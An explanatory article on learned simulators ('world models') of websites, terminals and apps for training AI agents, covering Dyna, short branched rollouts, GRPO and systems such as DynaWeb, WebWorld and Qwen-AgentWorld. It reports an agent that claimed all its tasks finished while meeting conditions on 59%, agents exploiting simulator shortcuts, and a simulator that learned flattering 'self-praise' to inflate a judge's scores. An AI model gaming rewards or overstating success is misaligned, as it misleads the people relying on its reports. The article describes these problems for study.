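# Learned simulators of websites, software and games for training AI agents

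## What is a learned simulator, and why train an agent in one?

A learned simulator is a model that predicts what a website, a program or a game will show after someone acts on it. Researchers usually call it a "world model". They train it on recordings of interactions (a page, a click on that page, the page that followed), then let an AI agent practise on its predictions instead of on the real thing. The theory goes back to about 1990, but most simulators for agents that run on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, date from 2025 and 2026.

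### Buying a train ticket on the live site

One test task for web agents in *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is to buy a Moscow–St. Petersburg train ticket for one passenger at the economy tariff. The purchase counts only if the site's log shows seven events: choosing the departure city, arrival city, date, train and tariff, then adding the ticket to the basket and paying successfully.

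Suppose an agent is learning to book a train ticket on a railway's live website. It takes *actions*, such as typing a city, opening the calendar or clicking on a date. After each action, the site returns an *observation*, such as page text or an image of the screen. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For agents like this, the policy is usually a language model that reads the task and the history so far, then writes the next action, such as "click the button labelled Economy".

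The *state* of the site is the whole situation behind the page at that moment, including the fares, the free seats, what is in the basket and whether the agent has logged in. Clicking "Economy" changes the state by putting a cheaper ticket in the basket. A *transition* is a step from one state, through an action, to the next state. A *rollout* (many papers say "trajectory") is a whole run of these steps, in this case from the search page to the confirmation.

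Each attempt ends with a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent did. Emelyanov and colleagues give a reward only if every condition is met, so an agent that buys the right ticket at the wrong tariff gets 0 despite meeting six of the seven conditions. Other groups give partial credit. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the fraction of checks passed, which would give the same purchase about 0.86. An agent's own report of success is a poor basis for a reward. One agent that Emelyanov and colleagues tested declared all 152 of its tasks finished but had met the conditions on 59% of them.

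*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on such rewards. The agent attempts the purchase many times, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the agent the right click, but the reward often comes late. If the agent picks the wrong tariff at the fifth step and receives a reward of zero only after payment, the algorithm can find the mistake only by comparing many attempts.

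The number of steps over which consequences count is the *horizon*. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, state the aim of training in the standard form, as a policy that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth 0.35 if γ is 0.9, and 0.90 if γ is 0.99. With a low γ, then, the agent has little reason to care at the search page about what happens at the till.

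### What the agent cannot see

The agent never sees the full state. The railway's database stays on the railway's servers, and the agent sees only the part that the current page displays. This kind of problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. A policy works from the history, not just the latest page, because the latest page may omit something the agent needs. For example, the payment form may no longer display the tariff that the agent chose three pages earlier.

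The agent usually receives even the visible page in a reduced form. A common choice is the *accessibility tree*, a structured text list of the page's visible elements that gives each one's role (such as link, button or text field) and label. It keeps most of the page's structure and is far shorter than the source code.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) trained a language model to act as a "learned web server" in place of a real website. The model receives the accessibility tree of the current page and the agent's action, then generates the page that would probably come next. If the agent clicks "Economy" on a railway booking page, for example, the model writes a page with an economy fare in the basket. The agent picks its next action from that page, and the process repeats until the agent stops. The agent never books a real seat or makes a payment. The result is an *imagined rollout*, a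 sequence of actions from the policy and observations from the simulator.

There is no database either. On the real site, a seat count on page five agrees with the one on page three because both come from the same record. In a simulator that predicts only observations, the count exists only as text, and only the model's training keeps the two pages consistent. The simulator of Ding and colleagues bases each prediction on the current page and the action, so it loses anything the page no longer shows. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulator the whole history of pages and actions. This helps, but the history doesn't determine seat counts that no page has shown yet. Another remedy is to write down the hidden facts, such as the timetable, the fares and the number of free seats, and give them to the simulator before the first click.

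### Three substitutes for the real site

Prediction is one of three ways in use to take an agent off the live web. The oldest is to build copies of websites by hand. The best-known example is *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which has an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store's content, plus a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. The sites run on open-source software that many real sites of these types use, and contain data sampled from real ones. Everything runs on the researcher's own machines in Docker containers, which are isolated packages containing a program and everything it needs, and a script resets each site to the same starting state.

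WebArena has 812 tasks, made from 241 fill-in-the-blank templates that annotators wrote. The copy has a real database, so the reward can be based on what actually happened. If the task is to place an order, the checking program looks for the order in the database. This is why so many studies of learned simulators use WebArena for their final evaluation. But WebArena is itself a substitute for the open web, and it leaves out some of what an agent meets there. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own hand-built rail site, which has no defences against bots, no real payment system and no content that changes from week to week.

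A language model can also write the code for a copy of a website. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, gave a coding agent screenshots of a site and had it program a working imitation with pages, internal logic and a database. This took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site on average. Once finished, such a *code-based environment* responds to a click by running its code, as any website does, without using the language model.

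In a learned simulator, the model generates the response to every click. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, using "symbolic synthesis" where rules or code determine the response and "neural synthesis" where a neural network produces it. Song and colleagues compared the two on five properties and marked environments simulated by a language model as failing on three: consistency between responses, stability over time, and whether someone can inspect why a response came out as it did. Programs passed on all five. Song and colleagues build programs themselves, so the comparison favours their own approach, but the three weaknesses follow directly from the lack of a database and code.

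### Why not train on the real thing?

Training an agent on live websites is slow. Xiao and colleagues point to network delays, page loading times and limits on how many requests a visitor may send. Many sites also try to block automated visitors. Chae and colleagues mention the blocking service Cloudflare and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs.

Emelyanov and colleagues tested agents on mock websites that ran locally. Their highest-scoring agent averaged under eight steps per task, fewer than any other they tested, but got through only 16.3 tasks an hour per worker. At that rate, a single worker would need more than nine hours to go through all 152 tasks once, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task. Part of that time goes to the agent's own language model generating its answers, and replacing the website would not reduce that part.

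Training on a live site can also do damage. An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and on a railway's site it could buy a ticket to the wrong city. Ding and colleagues list unintended purchases, account changes and data submissions among the irreversible actions an agent may take in training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, add deletions and note that most environments have no reliable way to reset. For training, the lack of a reset is almost as bad as the damage. Twenty attempts at the same purchase must all start from the same situation for the algorithm to compare them, but the railway won't put the seat back on sale after each one.

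Chen and colleagues also object that most existing environments offer a small, fixed set of tasks, and that adding more requires an expert to check that each new task is feasible. They add that the environments tend to run on Docker containers or virtual machines (complete computers imitated in software), and that running many of these at once takes a lot of engineering.

A hand-built copy such as WebArena solves the live web's problems of accidental purchases, CAPTCHAs and missing resets, but hand-built copies offer too few tasks and need heavy infrastructure. A learned simulator can help with both of these shortcomings, because the same model can imitate a railway's website in one rollout and a bank's in the next, with no software to install for either. Code written by a language model also makes new sites easy to produce, although each still has to run somewhere.

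*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a simulator, built by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, that covers seven kinds of environment, from web pages to the command line. Its larger version has 397 billion parameters, so each predicted response takes a fair amount of computing, and the paper expressly does not argue mainly from cost. It gives two other reasons for training agents in a simulator. First, a simulator can stand in for professional systems where real practice is impossible because the operations are irreversible or the software is private. Second, a plain-language instruction to the simulator can produce conditions that are rare in real use, such as a search that returns only part of the results, a service that fails now and then, or a disk that fills up halfway through an installation.

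In the ticket example, the instruction might be that the last economy seat sells out after the search but before the agent adds it to the basket, or that the first payment fails without an error message. A live site would rarely produce such a case, while a simulator can produce it in every second rollout until the agent handles it properly. A programmer could add the same faults to a hand-built copy, but would have to write code for each.

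Control seems to have made a difference in the team's own experiments. They trained an agent in simulated software tools and tested it on Tool Decathlon, a set of multi-step tasks across 32 real applications. When the simulator had no special instructions, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5. When the instructions described the hidden state and introduced targeted difficulties, the score rose to 36.1. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

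### Whether the practice is worth anything

Training on predicted pages is useful only if an agent that learns to buy tickets there can then buy one from the real railway. Carrying training over in this way is usually called *sim-to-real transfer*. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent does not need a perfectly realistic environment, only varied and informative experience in which actions have the right kind of consequences. A predicted rail site could have the wrong colours and invented train numbers and still teach the agent to check the tariff before it pays. The Qwen Team's search experiments offer some support for this. An agent trained on invented search results scored 50.3% on a test of real web research, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The simulator withheld full answers on purpose, which forced the agent to open and read pages, so here too the advantage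 may come more from the design of the exercise than from the accuracy of the imitation.

The agent may also learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose that in all the recordings used to train the simulator, people chose a tariff before they paid. The simulator then has no example of someone skipping that step, and it may well respond to the "Pay" button with a confirmation page. If a model also judges the rollout to set the reward, as in the work of Ding and colleagues, it may count that confirmation as a success. An agent that finds this shortcut will score well in the simulator but fail on the real site, where the payment form stays locked until the buyer picks a tariff. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. More practice in the same simulator will not fix it, because each time the shortcut earns a reward, training makes the agent more likely to use it.

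## How does an agent learn from experience that a model made up?

The basic method dates from 1990, when Richard Sutton published Dyna, a family of learning programs. A Dyna agent learns from each real step by trial and error and records what the step led to. Between real steps, it uses these records to generate imagined steps and learns from those in the same way.

### Sutton's Dyna

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes two versions. The simpler one, Dyna-Q, keeps a table with one number, Q, for every pair of a state and an action. Q estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state. The program repeats four steps:

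1. Take an action in the real environment, usually the one with the highest Q, and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Adjust the Q of that state and action.
3. Update the model by recording the reward and the next state.
4. Pick a state and an action, look up what the model predicts, and adjust Q as if the step had really happened. Do this k times, then return to step 1.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same rule:

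new Q = old Q + β × (r + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. Each update closes a fraction β, the learning rate, of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence.

Suppose a booking site has five pages in a fixed order: search, train, tariff, basket and confirmation. The agent can click "next" or "back", and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the confirmation page. Every Q starts at 0, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On its first attempt, the agent happens to click "next" four times and buys a ticket. The first three clicks don't change any Q, because they earn no reward and lead to pages whose values are still 0. The fourth raises the Q of "next" on the basket page to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

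Without imagined steps, the value of this success would move back one page per purchase and reach the search page only on the fourth. Dyna-Q can pass it back immediately because its model now holds all four clicks. If it imagines clicking "next" on the tariff page, the model predicts the basket page, and the Q for that click becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Two more imagined clicks carry the value back to the search page.

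| Q of "next" on each page | Search | Train | Tariff | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one real purchase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After an imagined click on the tariff page | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| After an imagined click on the train page | 0 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| After an imagined click on the search page | 0.046 | 0.101 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| After very many imagined clicks | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

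This is the luckiest order. If the program picks at random among the four recorded clicks, it needs twelve imagined clicks on average to reach the search page. The imagined clicks only let the program work out what the four real clicks already imply, so they add no new information about the website.

Sutton tested the other version of Dyna, which stores its policy separately from its value estimates, in a 6-by-9 grid maze. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the agent had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through its second trip, an agent with no imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

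Sutton also changed mazes while agents were using them. When a barrier closed the short path, the Dyna-Q agents found the longer one after about 800 steps. When a shortcut opened, only an agent with a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time found it. An agent soon discovers that a path in its model no longer exists, because it tries the path and fails, but it has no such reason to look for a path that its model lacks. To make either correction, the agent must keep taking steps in the real environment.

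### Short rollouts from real states

A lookup table was enough for a maze with fewer than 54 locations. Later researchers replaced it with neural networks, which can predict the result of a step that nobody has recorded. Those predictions may be wrong, and in an imagined rollout each one becomes the starting point for the next. If every predicted page had a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong page spoiled all the pages after it, a ten-page rollout would stay correct 60% of the time and a thirty-page rollout only 21%.

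Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, dealt with this by keeping imagined rollouts short. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), teaches simulated robots to move. It stores the steps the robot actually takes, picks a stored state at random, and lets the current policy and the model continue from there for k steps. They call this a *branched rollout* and note that the original Dyna is the case where k is 1.

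Starting from real states has two advantages. First, the stored steps are also the model's training data, so they determine where the model is accurate, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains. Second, real starting points let short rollouts cover a long task. On the booking site, a two-step rollout gets near the payment if it starts from a real basket page, but not if it starts from the search page. A separate estimate of long-term value, like Q in Dyna, accounts for rewards beyond the end of the rollout. Without it, the policy would pursue only the rewards inside very short rollouts and become shortsighted, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates with rollouts of zero length.

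Janner and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how well the policy will do in the real environment. With two of its terms combined, it is:

real return ≥ return on branched rollouts − 2R × [γᵏ × p / (1 − γ)² + k × m / (1 − γ)]

The return is the total discounted reward, and R is the largest possible reward for one step. The number p measures how far the current policy has moved from the policy that collected the stored states, and m is the model's error on a single step under the current policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term because they depend less on the states the old policy visited, but they increase the second because every extra prediction adds error.

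For example, with γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the bracket is 10 with no imagined steps, falls to its minimum of 8.3 at seven steps, and rises to 11.2 at twenty. If m were larger than p, the best length would be zero, so the model would be useless by this measure. The guarantee is very weak, because even at seven steps it subtracts 16.6R, while the agent's return can be at most 10R. The formula explains why a medium length can be best, but researchers have to find the actual length by experiment.

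Janner and colleagues got the best results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by lengthening the model's rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Rollouts kept at 1 step preserved much of the benefit, those of 200 steps gave worse results, and those of 500 were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their method, MBPO, needed 300,000 real steps to match what the same learning algorithm without a model achieved after 3 million.

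Short rollouts stop errors from building up, but they can't help if the model's first prediction is already bad. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) ran MBPO with one-step rollouts on fifteen tasks from another set of simulated robots, the DeepMind Control Suite. On six of them the policy never improved on random behaviour, while the same method without imagined data learned well. They concluded that the problem was fundamental, but in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) they traced the failures to two features of the model. It learned rewards and next states together on mismatched scales, which pushed its predicted rewards towards zero, and it predicted changes in the state instead of the new state. After they changed both, MBPO beat the version without imagined data on five of seven tasks where it had failed before.

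### The same loop with a language model

Training adjusts the weights of a language agent's model, because the agent can't keep a table of Q values for every possible web page. The imagined experience is text. In Ding and colleagues' version, the policy writes reasoning before each action, the simulator returns the next page, and a model scores the finished rollout 1 or 0. In Chen and colleagues' version, the simulator also supplies the reward, which is 1 only if the last step completes the task.

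One score for a whole rollout is hard to learn from. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from each point. For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about training a language model to solve mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It removes the critic and compares several attempts at the same task with each other. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

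advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the agent makes four imagined attempts to buy the same ticket, and the judge scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so each score is 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. (This calculation divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give ±0.87.)

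Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the two failures less likely. This update does not apply to the simulator's pages, because the policy did not write them. A failed attempt may have chosen the right train before picking the wrong tariff, but GRPO still makes every token the policy wrote in it less likely. Over many groups, the good steps also appear in successful attempts, which offsets the penalty.

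GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. It divides each token's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Ding and colleagues use a variant that computes one ratio for the whole rollout.

If all four attempts get the same score, none is better than the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) is about learning from such groups. Chen and colleagues make them less common by choosing tasks on which the current agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

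Wrong scores distort the comparison. If the fourth attempt succeeded only through the shortcut of paying without a tariff, its true score is 0. The correct scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have given an advantage of +1.73 to the valid purchase and −0.58 to each of the other attempts. The simulator's mistake raises the faulty purchase's advantage from −0.58 to +1 and lowers the valid purchase's from +1.73 to +1.

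This version of the loop lacks two of the older safeguards. First, GRPO has no critic to estimate future reward beyond the end of a short rollout, so the agent has to continue to the end of the task, and errors can build up throughout. Web tasks do take far fewer steps than the robot tasks of Janner and colleagues, which ran to 1,000. Second, Dyna corrects its model after every real step, whereas Ding and colleagues train their simulator beforehand on recorded web sessions.

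### Training, imitation and looking ahead

Researchers also use simulators in ways that involve no reinforcement learning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulators that work in text, separate uses during training from uses while the agent is doing its job. Training includes two quite different methods, so there are three uses in all:

- **Online training on imagined rollouts.** The current policy acts in the simulator, receives scores and changes, and the changed policy produces the next rollouts. Dyna and the system of Ding and colleagues both work this way.
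- **Producing trajectories for imitation.** An agent acts in the simulator, and researchers keep the rollouts that look successful. They then train a policy to reproduce the actions in them, as they would with recordings of a human expert.
- **Looking ahead before acting.** At each step, the agent uses the simulator to predict the results of several possible actions, then takes the one with the best predicted result. The policy stays as it was.

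Imitation data soon becomes outdated as the agent learns, because it records what an earlier policy did and contains little information about the current policy's mistakes. In a comparison on mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath*, training on correct answers from the starting model at first worked about as well as training on correct answers from the continually updated model, but it did clearly worse later.

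An agent that looks ahead with a simulator needs the simulator for as long as the agent is in use, and extra computing at every step. A simulator error can spoil a decision, but the policy does not learn the error. An agent trained in a simulator can then act without it, but may have learned its errors.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, tested both looking ahead and training with the same starting policy, on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. To look ahead, the policy proposed four actions, a simulator predicted what each would lead to, and a critic estimated the chance of success from there. Taking the action with the best estimate completed 66.4% of the games, against 56.9% for taking the action that the policy proposed most often. Replacing the predictions with the real results raised this to 70.4%. They then used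 the same kind of comparison to train the policy on 500 new games. After one round of training, the policy acting without the simulator or the critic improved from 57.1% to 65.3%, which is most of the gain from looking ahead.

The full method, WM-PPO, returns to short predictions from real states. The agent plays the real game, and at each step the simulator predicts one step ahead for each action the policy proposes, including those the agent does not take. A critic estimates the value of each predicted result, and the method gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that matched real outcomes earlier in training. With about the same number of real steps, WM-PPO reached 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO.

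An agent can also be trained to look ahead. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses GRPO, with groups of eight attempts, to train an agent to get better at writing out imagined results and comparing its options before it acts. The reward comes from carrying out the chosen actions, so the agent earns nothing for an imagined success that fails in practice.

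## How does a language model imitate a website, an app or a terminal?

A language model writes text by predicting one token after another. To turn it into a simulator, researchers give it the record of a session up to some action, such as a click or a typed command, and train it to continue with what the real environment returned. Xiao and colleagues minimize

−log P(next page | instruction, all earlier pages and actions)

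added up over the steps of each recorded session. This loss is 0 if the model gives the real page a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The formula also works for other environments. With commands in place of clicks and command output in place of pages, the same training produces a simulated terminal.

The simulator also needs a starting point, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* provides in a prompt with up to five parts: the simulator's job, the actions the agent may take, the starting state, a few example steps and any special conditions. For a terminal, the starting state lists the operating system, the installed packages and the disk space. The special conditions are plain-language instructions for faults, such as a disk that fills up during an installation. If the agent checks the disk after that fault, the simulator must also show a full temporary folder.

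### One click in two formats

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, give an example from WebArena's online shop. Someone looking at an orange vanilla tea clicks "Add to Wish List". The accessibility tree of the next page begins roughly like this, without the number that identifies each element:

```
RootWebArea 'My Wish List'
  link 'My Account'
  link 'My Wish List'
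  link 'Sign Out'
  link 'Skip to Content'
  link 'store logo'
  link 'My Cart'
  combobox 'Search'
  link 'Advanced Search'
  button 'Search'
  ...
```

A description of the same change could be a single sentence, such as "The wish list opens and now includes the orange vanilla tea." Almost everything below the first line of the tree was already on the tea's page. Simulators use these two formats and two others:

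| Output | What it saves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full accessibility tree | The agent can read it and choose its next click directly | Images and exact appearance; much of the text repeats the previous page |
| Description of the change | Most of the length | The page itself, so the agent has nothing to click next |
| Simplified list of elements | Markup and nesting that the model would otherwise have to reproduce | The page's structure; agents that read another format can't use it |
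| HTML that a browser then renders | Sharp text, and a picture for agents that work from screenshots | Photographs, which become labelled boxes |

The simplified list is the least portable. Word2World is a simulator that writes flattened text in the format of one shopping environment. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on pages in other formats, it scored close to zero, which they attribute mainly to the format mismatch.

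### From pages to changes and back

Chae, Kim and colleagues introduced the change description in WMA, a system that predicts outcomes before each action. They objected to predicting whole pages because the trees in their data were long, averaging about 4,000 tokens, and most of those tokens stayed the same after an action, so the model spent much of its training learning to copy.

In an initial test of whether existing models needed training to predict web pages, four commercial models had to pick the real next page from two similar candidates. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

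To collect training data, the researchers had a language model invent 870 tasks and an agent attempt them on WebArena, which gave about 14,000 steps. For each step, a program matched the elements of the old and new pages by name, role and position, then listed those the action had updated, deleted or added. A language model rewrote this list as a plain description. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to write the description from the task, the current page and the action.

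On 200 WebArena tasks, an agent that looked ahead with these descriptions succeeded 22.0% of the time. It succeeded 18.0% of the time with no predictions and 14.5% with a simulator trained to write full trees. But the format may matter less for a simulator with more training. Xiao and colleagues trained their simulator on far more data and compared the two formats on MiniWob++, a set of small web tasks. The agent scored 65.5% with trees and 65.2% with descriptions.

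Descriptions are also easier to leave vague than trees, which have to name the actual buttons. Of 50 wrong predictions that Chae, Kim and colleagues examined, 24% were true but too vague to be useful, such as "various order-related functionalities". Another 42% included things that should not have been there, such as products the shop did not sell, and 26% misjudged how a page works. In one such case, the agent typed a new search without deleting the old text from the box, and the simulator still predicted the right results for the new search.

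Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, used change descriptions in WebDreamer, another system for looking ahead. They first asked GPT-4o, a large commercial model, to describe the effects of each action, then trained a cheaper replacement, Dreamer-7B. To collect training data, a program visited sites listed in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and clicked, typed and selected options at random, with a preference for common actions. It took a screenshot before and after each action, and a model that reads images described the difference. This produced 3.1 million examples without anyone matching page elements. Dreamer-7B then supported an agent on live websites about as well as GPT-4o did.

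WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. To look further, a model had to propose a second action from a description of what the first would do. It often proposed something that sounded useful but was not available on the predicted page, so the imagined sequences all looked fairly promising and the agent had trouble telling them apart.

Training on imagined rollouts requires several steps in a row, so Ding and colleagues turned the description back into a page. Their simulator, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b, first describes what the action changes, then applies those changes to the current accessibility tree.

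The training data came from NNetNav, a collection of recorded web sessions. Ding and colleagues showed GPT-oss-120b the page before and after each action and had it describe what changed and explain its reasoning. They then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and description from only the earlier page and the action. They did not train it to edit the tree, because it could already do that when instructed.

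This method suits small changes, such as a menu opening. About 36% of the actions in the evaluation data loaded a different page, and the model has to invent most of the content of those pages. Its descriptions of smaller changes matched the real ones 97% of the time. A judge model rated about 12% of its full-page predictions completely wrong.

### WebWorld's browsing data

Dreamer-7B learned from single steps, which can't teach a model to carry a choice from one page to a much later one. For WebWorld, Xiao and colleagues collected whole sessions in three ways:

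- **Random browsing.** Programs took between 3 and 10 random actions on each site, which gave 293,511 sessions. The addresses came mostly from collections of web text used to train language models.
- **Exploration.** Agents set their own goals and browsed for up to 30 steps, which gave 38,356 sessions. Some prompts asked for actions with delayed effects, such as choosing size M, then blue, then adding the item to the basket.
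- **Set tasks.** Agents carried out tasks that a language model had written. The researchers kept the 94,001 successful sessions.

Xiao and colleagues count 1.06 million trajectories in total, but 547,758 of these are ordinary chats, questions and answers, or descriptions of page changes. The chats are there to keep the model from losing its general abilities. The other 511,000 or so are browsing records, including 47,855 that a program converted from accessibility trees into formats such as HTML and XML. The browsing records are much longer than the other items, so they make up 89% of the data by file size.

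In the first of two training stages, models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters learned to predict what followed each action. The largest took nearly 13 days on 16 A100 graphics processors. In the second stage, the models learned from 1,000 examples that included written reasoning before the predicted page. For the largest model, this took about three hours on eight processors. In a test with the smallest model, using 10,000 such examples gave no further improvement.

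Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict results that are too favourable to the agent. This may be partly because they discarded the set tasks that failed. A simulator trained on many completed bookings and few rejected ones has little basis for predicting a rejection. However, they did not test this explanation, and they did not apply this filter to the random sessions.

### Seven environments in one model

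The Qwen Team's simulator, which also comes in a smaller version with 35 billion parameters, imitates these seven kinds of environment:

| Environment | What the agent does | What the simulator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools | Calls a tool | Files, database records or other results |
| Web search | Searches or extracts a page | Search results or page text |
| Terminal | Types commands | The output and the next prompt |
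| Software engineering | Reads, edits and runs code | File contents, edits and error messages |
| Android | Taps, swipes and types | Screen elements and the app's state |
| Web browser | Clicks, types and navigates | The accessibility tree and browser state |
| Desktop | Uses a mouse and keyboard | The accessibility tree and window state |

The team gathered more than 10 million trajectories from three sources. It ran its own terminals, phones, browsers and desktops and had agents attempt generated tasks on them. It also cleaned up public records, such as terminal recordings, and reused sessions from the development of its other models. For the phone, browser and desktop data, it removed steps in which nothing visibly changed, usually because the system had responded slowly. Training on those steps would have taught the simulator to copy the old screen whatever the agent did.

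In the first stage, **continued pre-training**, the model learned to predict the environment's responses token by token, without writing any reasoning. The training data also included texts on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and industrial control, because a model can't imitate a hospital's information system without some medical knowledge.

Many tool responses contain almost nothing to learn. Suppose an agent uses a note-taking tool with the action "think: the basket is empty" and gets back "thought: the basket is empty". The team's program compares the different words in the action with those in the response:

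overlap = share of the action's words that appear in the response = 4/5 = 80%

novelty = share of the response's words that are not in the action = 1/5 = 20%

It also measures the overall similarity of the two sets of words and the relative length of the two texts. It uses these four numbers to sort each step into one of seven categories. A step with at least 70% overlap and less than 30% novelty is an "echo", and only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss. The share is 10% for other routine repetition, 50% where a long input produces only a short status message, and 100% in the remaining categories, including commands that open a file. The skipped tokens stay in the history because later responses may depend on them.

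This rule compares a response with the action, not with the previous page, so it does not address the repetition that bothered Chae, Kim and colleagues. If the agent clicks "Economy" and the site returns nearly the same page as before, the page still counts as new because most of its words are absent from the short click command.

**Supervised fine-tuning**, or training on worked examples, then taught the model to reason before predicting. A general-purpose model wrote three answers for each of 10,250 cases. A judge model picked the best one, and the team dropped the case if that answer scored too low, which left 7,094 examples.

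The reasoning matters most when an effect has a distant cause. In one terminal session, the agent requests data from a local server and passes the result to a program that formats it. The server never started because it needs Node.js, which is not installed. The request returns nothing, and the formatting program fails on the empty input with a particular error message. To predict that message, the simulator has to connect it to Node.js being missing since the start of the session.

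In the last stage, **reinforcement learning**, the simulator itself is the policy, and its action is to write a prediction. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 separately on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism, and completeness without padding. The reward is the average score multiplied by five, so it runs from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 25 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong.

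The team combined the judge's scores and the program's checks in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this ratio weights the two scores for each prediction, a prediction that averages 3 points from the judge gets 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 16 if it passes the check and 13.5 if it fails.

Two simpler rewards worked badly. In one, the judge decided whether the new prediction or one from the untrained starting version was closer to the real response. Learning was slow, because a choice between two options carries little information and the judge was inconsistent when both were plausible. In the other, the judge had to tell the prediction from the real response. Training barely progressed, because the judge's choice becomes arbitrary once the two are almost identical.

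The skills learned in this stage carried over between environments. When the team took a model with no simulator training and ran reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, the model's predictions for software tools, search and software engineering also improved.

### Collapse and self-praise

The reinforcement learning failed in two ways. The first failure came from how the team split its recordings into training examples. A terminal session of 12 steps can supply 12 examples, each asking for the next response after a longer part of the session, so each example has only one more step than the one before. Training on many such overlapping examples quickly collapsed. The team links this to a known problem in training agents, in which the rewards stop varying and the policy deteriorates. It solved the problem by taking only one step from each session.

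The second failure was *self-praise*. The simulator learned to add remarks to its predictions that made the judge score them higher, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Neither addition made the predictions more accurate. An agent training in such a simulator could also mistake these remarks for confirmation that its action had worked.

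Given the weights, the program's checks alone could not stop this. Suppose flattery raises the judge's average from 3 points to 4. A prediction that fails the check then gets 0.9 × 20 = 18, more than the 16 for a prediction that passes without flattery. The team therefore had the judge require an exact match wherever the right answer is fixed, as when a command prints a file, so that praise earns nothing there. It also gave the judge only the marked prediction, without the simulator's reasoning. Exact matching cannot be used for values such as a process number or the time of day, which only have to look plausible because no simulator could reproduce the real ones.

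### Predicting the screen

Many agents work from screenshots, and text leaves out much of what a screenshot shows. Even a simulator that writes text descriptions can work better with a screenshot as input. When Chae, Kim and colleagues gave a small simulator the screenshot as well as the page text, the agent using it succeeded on 36.7% of one set of web tasks, up from 23.7%.

Generating the next screenshot directly is difficult because an image model has to draw every letter. A slightly wrong patch of sky still looks like sky, but a few wrong pixels can make a small button label unreadable. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ViMo*, therefore separated the words from the picture. Their simulator of phone apps predicts a screen in four steps:

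1. Text-recognition software finds the words on the current screen, and the system covers them with white boxes. It leaves fixed text, such as the letters on a keyboard, in place.
2. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing random noise, draws the next screen from this version and the agent's action. It draws boxes where the new text should go.
3. A language model looks at the boxes and their surroundings and writes the words for each one.
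4. The system places the words in the boxes, in a size and colour that fit.

The image model only has to determine where the text goes and how much room it needs. Luo and colleagues trained it on recordings of 18,450 actions across 19 apps.

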